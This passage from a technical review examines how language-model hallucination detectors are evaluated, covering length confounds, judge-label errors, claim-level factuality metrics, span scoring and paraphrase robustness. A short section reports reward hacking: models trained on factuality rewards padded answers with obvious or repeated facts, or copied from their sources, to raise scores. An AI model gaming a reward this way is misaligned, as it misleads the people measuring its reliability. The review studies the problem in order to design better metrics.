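If length is a shared cause, length alone should score very well as a detector under ROUGE-L labels and less well under a judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports enough figures to check this. The table compares the length of a single answer with the detector, out of six, that had the best average in each setting.

| Generator and prompt | ROUGE-L labels: length / best detector | Judge's labels: length / best detector |
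|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 / 0.765 | 0.643 / 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 / 0.783 | 0.671 / 0.784 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 / 0.817 | 0.644 / 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 / 0.830 | 0.693 / 0.732 |

Under ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in each answer beat every detector in three of the four settings, and it scored 0.934 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. A test of factuality isn't trustworthy if an evaluator can get a nearly perfect score without reading the answers. Under the judge's labels, answer length never beat the best detector.

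Averaged over question sets, semantic entropy beat all three of the paper's length measures (the length of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation of length over ten samples) for both generators, with and without examples. Among the 12 individual comparisons under the judge's labels, a length measure scored higher once, by 0.705 to 0.698, and tied once. The paper's introduction claims that simple length measures can match or exceed detectors like semantic entropy, but this is a fairer description of how they compare with other detectors. With five examples, the mean length of Mistral's samples averaged 0.713, ahead of everything except semantic entropy.

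Even when labels are reliable, answer length helps predict hallucination, because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on its one dataset with widely varying answer lengths, one generator's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. The study found no recurring link between length and the detectors it tested, so not all detectors depend on length as much as EigenScore does.

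This information disappears when the answers are all about equally long. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports an AUROC of 0.782 for length over all its questions but 0.449 on targeted questions, where the replies were uniformly short. In one of the Wrocław team's experiments, incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones when the prompt asked for brief answers, but the averages were practically equal when it asked for detailed ones. Differences like these may also explain why length came last under judge labels in the Apple-led study, which asked for a single brief but complete sentence. In the evaluation by Ielanskyi and colleagues, however, length finished in the top three more often than perplexity, even when they averaged over several judges.

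The Wrocław prompts also changed the error rate, with accuracy falling from 69.7% for the brief prompt to 60.4% for the detailed one. The paper describes length as a contributing cause of hallucination in one section but states in an appendix that it is not a direct cause. The experiment can't show whether length directly causes hallucination, because asking for detail changes what the generator writes about as well as how much, and the judge may make more errors on long answers.

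A detector can also match the AUROC of a strong length baseline without just measuring length. The detector might catch invented names in short answers while the baseline catches rambling. To find out, an evaluator has to measure what the detector adds to a model that already uses length. *HalluCXR* did this for some simple features. A model using length alone reached 0.843, and adding the generator's confidence, the type of query and one other feature raised this only to 0.858. This result doesn't show whether semantic entropy or a good probe would also add little.

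Another way to check whether a detector is only measuring length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) split its test outputs into four equal groups by length and computed AUROC within each. Its detector, which uses the generator's internal states, scored between 0.955 and 0.980, compared with 0.894 to 0.968 for an outside judge. A detector that only measured length would have dropped to near 0.5 in the narrow groups. But the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still vary a lot within it.

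An evaluator can also measure the correlation between score and length with correctness held fixed, which is closer to what the derivation requires. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a confidence score taken from the first token of the answer. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the score's correlations with length were −0.13 to −0.16 but shrank to −0.02 to −0.04 after accounting for correctness, so nearly all the apparent length effect arose because wrong answers were longer. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral remained after the same adjustment, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) compares scores with length among correct answers only and also counts false alarms by length. Its detector depended less on length than a simpler one but still raised more false alarms on the longest answers. Both checks need trustworthy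 labels, because a length-biased label source would mark many long, correct answers as incorrect.

### Errors in the judge's labels

The judge also makes mistakes, but they probably don't explain why its labels give lower scores than the older ones. If its errors are unrelated to the detector, the formula estimates their effect. In the Wrocław sample of 200 answers, people agreed with 73.6% of the judge's "hallucinated" labels and 97.2% of its "sound" labels, which gives a factor of 0.71. Perplexity's 0.584 would then correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.62. This correction is rough because the sample was unrepresentative, but the factor would have to be 0.24 for the true AUROC to be the older 0.852. Labels that bad would be hard to reconcile with how often the judge agreed with people.

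The correction implies that the judge's labels make detectors score somewhat lower than they should. Some of the drop from ROUGE-L scores to judge scores therefore comes from the judge's errors, and the ranking is safer to use than the size of the drop.

The objection is more serious if the judge's errors favour particular detectors, which could happen in several ways. For example, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* warns about using the same model to label answers and as part of the detector. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it may accept that answer in both roles, though a judge that sees the reference answer should make this mistake less often.

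Length can also affect judges. Valjakka and colleagues showed that a judge with a faithfulness-style prompt flags true details that the reference lacks, and longer answers contain more of these. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, the outside judge's errors correlated with length at 0.173, while the internal detector's errors correlated at no more than 0.091 with any feature examined. The 0.173 correlation is weak, and that judge was acting as a detector rather than labelling answers against references. Still, judge labels probably retain some length bias, which would help EigenScore and eRank. It might also help semantic entropy a little, since samples that add different details may be placed in different meaning groups.

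Refusals could add to this. The Wrocław judge's labels count them as hallucinated, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". Where refusals are common, length therefore scores higher as a hallucination detector because it picks them out. *CHORD* has its judge mark abstentions as a separate category before reducing the labels to two, so an evaluator can compute AUROC with and without them.

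A second judge is only a limited check on the labels. The Wrocław team compared GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 and found kappas of 0.854 to 0.939 on the three question sets they kept. Kappa was only 0.714 on TruthfulQA, which they dropped. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may share a bias that high agreement doesn't rule out.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing a detector's AUROC separately under several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. They found that with a single judge, the choice of judge alone gave AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is more than the gaps between many detectors in the Wrocław results. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation. But they estimated this by drawing at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 judge runs. Averaging four such draws always halves the standard deviation, so the result doesn't show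 that the judges' errors are independent.

They also suggest tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as code that must pass unit tests. These tasks don't need a judge, but a detector that works well on code may not work well on trivia. For question answering, scoring the detectors against human labels is a more direct test. *The Illusion of Progress* used its 200 human-labelled answers to validate the judge but based its detector comparisons on the automatic labels. Scoring the same detectors on a larger, randomly chosen set of human-labelled answers would show whether semantic entropy's lead under the judge is real.

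## Long answers: checking claims and locating errors

A single label gives little information about a long answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods meant to make models more factual. The baseline, Llama-3.1-8B without this training, wrote 490 biographies. VeriScore, an automatic claim checker from 2024, found an average of 27.6 claims in each and evidence for only 12.0 of them. If one unsupported claim makes an answer count as hallucinated, most of these biographies get the same label, whether they contain one wrong date or are invented throughout. The label also doesn't show readers which claims to correct.

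Evaluators therefore check each claim separately or mark the words that are wrong. Both give more detail, but they require choices that can affect the score more than the answer's quality does.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a generator writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband. Her work is still inspiring. She won the chemistry prize in 1912." The last date is wrong, because she won that prize in 1911.

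A language model usually splits the text into claims, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. If the birth sentence counts as one claim, two of three checkable claims are true (67%). If its place and year count separately, three of four are true (75%). If the last sentence also becomes two claims, that she won the prize and that she won it in 1912, four of five are true (80%). The split can also change between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

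Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the checker sees it without the rest of the answer. "She won the chemistry prize in 1912" must become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912". *TriQua* (2026) tests this by having a judge read the claim alone and look for pronouns and phrases like "the study" that need an explanation. Universally known things such as the Moon are exempt.

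An evaluation must remove opinions such as "Her work is still inspiring", which no evidence could settle, and claims that the available evidence doesn't cover. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked medical answers against treatment guidelines, and their program set aside statements about the individual patient. Such filters are imperfect. In an audit of 300 claims from VeriScore, two members of Amatya's team both judged that 24 weren't claims at all. VeriScore had also extracted bare song titles from one biography and labelled them as supported.

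These steps can come in a different order. With the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model first selects what is checkable, then makes the sentence self-contained, identifies how its parts are related, and finally splits it. It can stop early if a sentence has no checkable content or can't stand alone. Identifying relationships before splitting helps preserve claims about causes. If a program splits "She left Warsaw because its university did not admit women" into two facts, it loses the claim about her reason.

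An evaluator can test the step that splits an answer into claims separately from the step that checks them. *EAVer* (2026) compares the extracted claims with a reference list and penalises both missing and surplus claims. It pairs claims by the similarity of their text, so it could match a claim about 1911 with one about 1912. When Masimov and colleagues grouped claims for their audit, they avoided this problem by never treating two claims as the same if any number differed.

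### Finding evidence and deciding

For each remaining claim, a program searches for evidence and a checker, usually a judge, compares the claim with that evidence. VeriScore uses ten web search results and returns "supported" or "unsupported". If the search finds nothing about a claim, the label is "unsupported" whether the claim is true or false, so VeriScore measures faithfulness to the search results. Masimov and colleagues used a checker with three labels (supported, refuted and unverifiable) and counted only refuted claims as errors.

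The choice of evidence can affect scores more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, the untrained model's score fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and two of the trained models that had scored below the untrained model now scored above it. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

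Checkers also misread the evidence they have. In a manual review of errors, *VeriTrail* (2025) found that its checker wrongly accepted claims mainly because it drew invalid inferences or overlooked part of a claim. It wrongly rejected claims for more varied reasons, such as missing context or the need to combine distant passages.

Two audits from 2026 suggest that acceptances are much more reliable than rejections. Among the claims in the 300-claim audit on which both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore accepted 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If 97% of those and 35% of the rejected claims had support, the share of supported claims would be about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed several models and deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims.

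The cardiology audit is more thorough. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without seeing the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims under four search configurations, three times each. The researchers then examined all 606 rejections:

| What the audit found | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
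| Another source supported the claim | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of a guideline | 37 |

An evaluator who trusted the checker would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as the checker had really found. A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

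A checker need not be especially careless to produce these results. If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, about 13,800 were right, so the 235 mistaken rejections are only 1.7% of the claims that agreed with the guidelines. The mistaken rejections nearly outnumber the real errors because real errors were rare.

Although the error rate among accepted claims is low, it implies about 452 missed errors (95 to 963), compared with the 284 that the checker caught. The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error after automatic correction, but this figure excludes the missed errors because it counts only errors in claims that the checker was still rejecting at the end.

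### Precision needs a measure of coverage

The usual score for a long answer is factual precision. If the answer has T checkable claims and evidence supports S of them,

P = S/T.

P is different from a detector's precision. Papers usually compute P for each answer and average the results, which gives short and long answers equal weight. This is why the untrained model's biographies score 0.351 even though 12.0/27.6 is 0.43.

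Ranking models by precision alone favours short answers, because a model can raise its precision by writing less. Among the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, FAITH had the highest precision, 0.374, but it produced biographies of about three words, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer responses had lower precision in ordinary text too, mainly because the models had used up the facts they could state correctly.

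Evaluators need a second number for how much correct information the answer contains. Ordinary recall would require a list of everything a good answer should include, which rarely exists. SAFE, a method from 2024, instead sets a target of K supported claims:

R_K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K).

With K = 20, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.60 and an F1@K of 0.53. FAITH's F1@K on biographies is about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

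The weakness is K, which VeriScore sets to the median number of claims per response in the dataset, so its value depends on which models are compared. When Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of K from earlier comparisons, the untrained model scored 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as semi-arbitrary and reports S directly, alongside precision. This is easier to interpret, though S still counts an irrelevant claim as much as an important one.

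Other work from 2025 and 2026 replaces K with a list of facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies tasks where the prompt supplies the claims the answer should contain, so K is the number of those claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares the answer with a list of extracted facts and gives more weight to important ones, such as the main events of a person's life. This second method comes closest to what a reader would mean by coverage, but the evaluator has to justify both the list and the weights.

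Evaluations also need a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. FAITH's precision on general instructions was 0.101 when these answers scored zero and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

### FActScore and what followed

*FActScore* (2023) established this approach by splitting biographies into "atomic facts" and measuring the share that a knowledge source supported. Human checkers gave ChatGPT, then a leading model, a score of 58%. Because human checking was expensive, the paper introduced an automatic version and used it on 12 more models. FActScore measured only precision and left recall to later work.

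SAFE extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. It rewrote vague references, dropped claims that weren't relevant to the question and checked the rest by web search. The developers of VeriScore, released the same year, argued that SAFE's relevance check also removed many claims worth checking, so they left it out. VeriScore instead extracted only verifiable claims, using neighbouring sentences for context. In 2026, Amatya and colleagues' comparison and *Only Say What You Know* both still used VeriScore, the latter with GPT-5.

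All three methods could reward padding. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of Mistral-7B to fill biographies with obvious facts and another to repeat easy ones. The normal model had a FActScore of 54.0%, while the version trained on obvious facts scored 83.0% and the one trained to repeat scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% after training on obvious facts.

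To counter padding, Jiang and colleagues filter the claims after splitting an answer and before checking them. The filter keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim entails another, so a repeated fact counts only once. A claim's informativeness, or weight, is the negative logarithm of its probability given something trivially true of any subject, such as "this is a person". A claim with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with probability 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. With the filter, the normal model scored 49.6%, the version that wrote obvious facts 36.2% and the repetitive version 21.9%. These results show that padding no longer raises the score, but without human scores for comparison, they don't show that 49.6% is accurate.

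The problem persisted in 2026, when VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman. Amatya and colleagues found that, for models that wrote at length, removing claims that a language model labelled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are upper limits on how much irrelevant claims had raised precision, because annotators agreed with only 55% of the audited "irrelevant" labels. SAFE's relevance check and VeriScore's decision to drop it therefore both had drawbacks.

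Padding matters more when developers use claim scores as training rewards. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, initially without its relevance reward. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. The team used only about a tenth of the original training, so the result may not hold for the full method, but it shows that the factuality score can reward padding. Faithfulness rewards have a similar weakness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that training could raise them by teaching the model to copy from its sources.

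Newer checkers mostly change the order and size of the checks. *EAVer* groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses evidence, because searching separately for every claim is slow and expensive. *ElementCheck* (2026) adapts the unit it checks to the complexity of the sentence. It also provides 5,020 sentences from 380 responses, with verdicts based on human annotation, so evaluators can test a checker directly, whereas SAFE and VeriScore had mainly been used to score generators.

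### From claims to a label for the whole answer

Some uses still require one label per answer, such as when an application has to decide whether to show it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses the strictest rule, which flags an answer if any claim in it is unfaithful. This rule follows the formulas for both faithfulness and factual correctness. It would be correct if every claim verdict were correct, but an imperfect checker's small errors accumulate across claims.

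Suppose a checker has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others, and it flags an answer if it rejects any claim. The chance that it accepts all 20 claims of a fully correct answer is 0.97²⁰, or 0.54, so it flags 46% of such answers. It flags 14% of correct answers with five claims and 78% of those with 50. The labels therefore depend on answer length, as they do with ROUGE-L. To keep false alarms at 5% for 20-claim answers, the checker could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 390.

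Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If one missing document causes several wrong rejections in the same answer, the errors fall in fewer answers, so a smaller share of answers is flagged.

More lenient rules reduce false alarms but miss more errors. The table assumes 20 claims and a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and catches 40% of false ones. The 40% figure is close to what Masimov and colleagues found for a single run, which caught 36% to 41% of the errors the audit had confirmed.

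| Rule for flagging an answer | Fully correct answers flagged | Answers with one false claim flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rejected claim | 46% | 66% |
| At least two rejected claims | 12% | 24% |
| Precision below 90% (at least three) | 2% | 5% |
| At least one rejection that a second judge confirms | 25% | 49% |

No rule reliably separates answers that contain a false claim from those that don't. The strict rule flags 66 of 100 answers with a false claim, but 26 of those are flagged correctly only by accident, because the checker missed the false claim and rejected a true one. A rule that requires two rejections will almost certainly pass an answer with one false claim unless the checker also wrongly rejects a true one.

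*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) uses a second check of this kind, in which a coding agent re-examines every claim that the first model labelled contradictory. If the second check's errors were independent of the first's, false alarms would almost disappear. The last row of the table instead uses rates from the cardiology study, where GPT-5.4 rechecked the rejected claims against the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors but also repeated 113 of the 235 mistaken rejections. Masimov and colleagues call GPT-5.4 an independent judge, although it had also written the answers.

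Voting helps less than one might expect for the same reason. The cardiology audit grouped repeated rejections of the same claim and found 160 distinct claims, 59 of them real errors. Counting how many of the four search configurations led to a rejection gives these results:

| Reject a claim if | Rejected claims that were real errors | Known real errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| any configuration rejects it | 37% | 100% |
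| at least two do | 42% | 78% |
| at least three do | 51% | 64% |
| all four do | 56% | 53% |

The 100% is true by definition, because the audit covered only claims that at least one configuration had rejected. Even unanimous rejections were wrong or disputable 44% of the time. Repeating the check is more useful for finding errors than for confirming them. When a claim was flagged if any of a configuration's three runs rejected it, the check caught 71% to 80% of the known errors, about twice as many as a single run. However, this method also includes the false alarms from all three runs.

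False rejections can also introduce new errors if a system rewrites every claim the checker rejects. Of the 49 genuine errors the checker still flagged in the cardiology study's final answers, 17 came from the corrections. Having a person check rejected claims is therefore a good use of limited time. Where a detector can score individual claims, testing it at that level avoids the combining rule.

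### Marking the wrong words

Claims are paraphrases of the answer's text, so a reader can't always tell from a rejected claim which words to change. Some test sets therefore contain answers in which people have marked the erroneous passages, called spans. A detector has to mark the same spans.

Scores on this task are still modest. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) tested several methods on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied texts. Scoring was by character. Precision is the share of characters marked by the detector that people had also marked, recall is the share of characters marked by people that the detector found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The best F1 was 64.4% on question answering and 47.6% on news summaries, each from a different method. Only 5.4% of the characters in the question-answering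 test set and 2.9% in the summary test set were hallucinated, which makes high precision hard to achieve.

Yamada and Arase's own method misjudged contradictions more often than invented additions. In a manual check, it misjudged 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source and 12 of 71 that had no basis in it. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and an average over both types would hide it.

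One of their examples also shows why these scores are hard to interpret. The source says that a disability law applies to employers with four to fifteen employees, while the answer says "twenty or more employees". One annotator might mark the whole phrase and another only "twenty". Both have found the error, but if one annotator's marks are scored against the other's, no spans match exactly, and the character-level F1 is 0.40 because "twenty" covers only six of the phrase's 24 characters.

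Belikova and Rykov measured the effect of such differences in *Mycelium*, using the English test set of Mu-SHROOM. Several annotators marked the answer in each of its 154 examples, producing 1,665 sets of marks. Among 6,280 pairs of differing, non-empty sets, 22.3% were nested, meaning one annotator had marked the same places as the other but more narrowly.

They then treated each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's prediction and built the reference from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of these annotators marked, and the union reference contains every character that at least one marked. The predictions are the same for both references, so any difference in score comes from the reference.

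Exact-match F1 counts a predicted span as correct only if it starts and ends at the same characters as a reference span. Belikova and Rykov proposed an alternative, Span Coverage F1, which accepts narrower marks:

P_cov = the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span

R_cov = the share of reference spans that contain at least one entire predicted span

Span Coverage F1 = 2 · P_cov · R_cov / (P_cov + R_cov).

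If the reference is "twenty or more employees", predicting "twenty" scores 1. If the reference is "twenty", predicting "twenty or more employees" scores 0, because the prediction extends beyond the reference. Character-level F1 is 0.40 in both cases.

The table compares these measures with character IoU, which is the number of characters marked in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the number marked in either. The last column shows results from a test in which the prediction marked only one character in each reference span.

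| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Exact-match F1 falls by three-quarters when the reference changes from majority to union, because a broad union rarely has the same boundaries as one person's marks. Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750 because those marks are more likely to fit inside the broader reference. The rise follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that the measure is more accurate.

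In the one-character test, the predictions covered only 3.1% of the reference characters on average but earned full credit. A detector could exploit this weakness by shrinking every mark to its most suspicious character. It would still have to find each error, so the score is useful, but a reader who saw one highlighted letter wouldn't know how much of the sentence to distrust. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU.

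Human agreement is a more realistic standard for detectors than a perfect score. On Mu-SHROOM, a human annotator reached a character F1 of only 0.653 against the majority of the others. A detector with a similar score there would mark errors about as consistently as another person would. Both would score poorly on exact-match F1.

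## Robustness to changes of wording

An evaluation's labels should depend on meaning, not phrasing, whether they apply to whole answers, claims or spans. If rewording a true answer changes its label, scores based on such labels partly measure phrasing, and a detector that reacts to the same phrasing will look better than it is.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Wording invariance means that a label stays the same when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. Meaning sensitivity means that a label changes when a small edit makes a true answer false or a false one true. A label source needs both, because either is easy to achieve alone. A source that labels every answer correct is perfectly invariant but never detects an error. Exact match rejects every edit that makes a correct answer false, but it also rejects nearly every paraphrase.

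Some metrics give nearly every output the same label. On two of the dialogue sets used by Kulkarni and colleagues, UniEval's consistency score and a version of BERTScore both flagged almost every reply. Rewording the replies would change few of these labels, so both metrics would score very highly on a test that measured only invariance to wording.

### A test with paired answers

The test starts with answers that people have already labelled. For each one, the evaluator writes a paraphrase and a minimal edit that changes whether it is true, such as a new date, a different name or a negation. The label source then labels all three versions, and the evaluator reports two flip rates:

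F_wording = the share of paraphrases whose label differs from the original's;

F_meaning = the share of truth-changing edits whose label differs from the original's.

The ideal values are 0 and 1. ROUGE-L is simple enough to test by hand. In the table, the numbers in brackets are ROUGE-L scores, and the threshold is 0.3. Each original answer is identical to the reference, so it scores 1.

| Reference and original answer | Paraphrase | Edit that makes it false |
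|---|---|---|
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra (0.29, flips) | Sydney (0, flips) |
| the Battle of Hastings | Hastings (0.40) | the Battle of Naseby (0.75) |
| 24 episodes | twenty-four (0, flips) | 23 episodes (0.50) |
| 1912 | in 1912 (0.67) | 1913 (0, flips) |
| It sank on its maiden voyage | The ship went down on its first trip (0.29, flips) | It did not sink on its maiden voyage (0.71) |

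F_wording is 3/5 and F_meaning is 2/5, so these labels change more often when the wording changes than when the truth changes. The examples are deliberately awkward, and a real test would need far more, but they show how word overlap can fail both requirements at once.

The difference F_meaning − F_wording is a useful summary. It is 1 for a perfect label source and 0 for a constant one. Its expected value is also 0 for a source that ignores the text and flags each version at random with probability h, because two of its labels differ with probability 2h(1 − h) whether the evaluator has changed the wording or the truth. In the table, the difference is −0.2.

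Flip rates alone don't measure whether the labels are right. A label source that swapped "sound" and "hallucinated" on every answer would also have flip rates of 0 and 1. The evaluator should also count how often all three versions get the right label. ROUGE-L labels all three correctly only for "1912".

A judge can also give different labels to the same text on different runs, so the test needs a third set in which nothing changes. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, 6 labels flip when the judge labels the same text again, 16 flip after a paraphrase and 170 flip after an edit. The rates are 3%, 8% and 85%, so rewording accounts for about five percentage points of the 8%. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for that 8% runs from roughly 5% to 13%, so a much smaller test would be too imprecise to be useful.

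The evaluator should also report results separately for each type of edit, because a judge may detect a wrong name but miss a wrong date. A judge that lacks the date of Canberra's founding may accept both "founded in 1913" and "founded in 1813". It passes any paraphrase test on this answer, and only the edited date shows that its label didn't depend on the fact.

### Which changes should leave the label alone

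The correct label for an edited answer depends on the criterion. In this example, the question is again about Australia's capital, and the reference answer and the original answer are both "Canberra".

| New answer | What changed | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | wording | sound | sound |
| Canberra. Canberra. | repetition | sound | sound |
| I think it's Canberra | confidence | sound | sound |
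| An Australian city | precision | sound | sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1913 | true detail added | hallucinated | sound |
| Canberra, founded in 1813 | false detail added | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| It isn't Canberra | negation | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Sydney | name | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Only the first two new answers are true paraphrases. Changes of precision and confidence keep the label here, but they don't always. If the wrong answer to the *Titanic* question is "1913", changing it to "the early twentieth century" makes it true. Hedging "Sydney" with "I think" leaves it hallucinated under both criteria, but not for an evaluator who follows Kim and colleagues in counting only confident errors as hallucinations. These changes belong in separate sets, each with its expected label written down before the test.

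Language models can write paraphrases quickly, but they may drop a hedge, round a number or correct the error the answer was chosen for, so people should check each paraphrase against the original. An entailment model can filter out bad pairs by testing whether each version follows from the other. It should not be the same model whose labels are being tested, because it would remove the pairs it tends to misjudge.

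An edit meant to make a false answer true succeeds only if it corrects every error. If an answer contains two errors and the edit corrects only one, the answer is still hallucinated and its label should stay the same.

### What to vary

The answer isn't the only text that can change. An evaluator can vary five things, one at a time:

- **The answer**, as above.
- **The question shown to the judge**, with the answer held fixed. Putting the reworded question to the generator would produce a new answer and test the generator instead.
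- **The reference.** If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings", ROUGE-L accepts "the Battle of Naseby" with a score of 0.75. If it is just "Hastings", the same wrong answer scores 0.
- **The judge's prompt**, with the same criterion in different words.
- **The judge's version**, with all the text unchanged.

Translation is an especially demanding paraphrase because it replaces nearly every word. ROUGE-L gives "Deutschland" a score of 0 against "Germany", and *The Illusion of Progress* cites a 2024 study of multilingual text in which word overlap was less reliable than entailment models. Evaluators also have to translate the truth-changing edits, because otherwise a judge that reads a language poorly and accepts everything written in it would look perfectly invariant.

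### Repeating the answer

The repetition experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* is close to a pure test of invariance, since duplicating the sentences of an answer adds no claims. These are the detector's AUROCs on Mistral-7B's answers for all three question sets:

| Question set | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
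| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The unnamed detector is probably perplexity, but the SQuAD value of 0.842 is unexplained. Perplexity scored 0.516 on that set, and 0.842 doesn't match the score of any detector or length measure in the full results, with or without example answers in the prompt.

The cause of the rise is clearer. If a correct answer has n words and contains a one-word reference, its ROUGE-L score is 2/(n + 1). Repetition increases n and nothing else:

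| Words in the original answer | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A correct three-word answer passes at 0.50 and fails at 0.29 after one repetition.

A small example shows how repetition raises the measured AUROC. Three correct answers have one, three and ten words, and a wrong answer has two. All the questions have one-word references. A detector that rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong has a true AUROC of 0.33, because the wrong answer is longer than only one of the three correct ones. ROUGE-L accepts the answers of one and three words and rejects the other two, so the measured AUROC is 0.75. Repeating every answer once doubles its length, so the detector still ranks the answers in the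 same order. But ROUGE-L now also rejects the three-word answer, and this change of label raises the measured AUROC to 1.

Much the same should hold for perplexity. Once a model has written a sentence, it usually assigns a very high probability to the tokens of an exact copy. If those probabilities were all 1, an answer that appears m times would have

new perplexity = exp(−(1/(mT)) Σ log p_t) = (old perplexity)^(1/m),

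where T is the number of tokens in one copy. This transformation preserves the order of the answers, so it can't change AUROC. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the detector's scores after repeating the answers, but if they kept the old scores, the order is unchanged as well. Either way, most of the rise should come from the labels. Real probabilities are slightly below 1, so this is an approximation.

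The NQ-Open result also shows why an overall flip rate can mislead. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's 3,610 original answers, or about 282. Repetition rarely turns a rejected answer into an accepted one, so it could have changed little more than 8% of the labels, yet AUROC rose by 0.112. AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every sound one, so relabeling part of such a small sound group can change the score substantially. Evaluations should therefore report flip rates separately for answers originally labeled sound and those originally labeled hallucinated.

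The experiment is strong evidence against ROUGE-L labels, but it doesn't compare them with a judge's labels. A judge would probably ignore a repeated sentence, and this would be easy to test by having a judge label the same answers.

### Removing added detail

Valjakka and colleagues shortened answers instead. For each of the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract the part that answered the question. The model could only delete words. People then compared each extract with the original, without seeing the reference or the judge's label, and rejected two extracts. For the other 138, the mean length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

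GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the short ones (23.2%). All of these flags were false alarms according to the human labels for factual correctness.

| | Short version flagged | Short version accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 28 | 45 |
| Original accepted | 4 | 61 |

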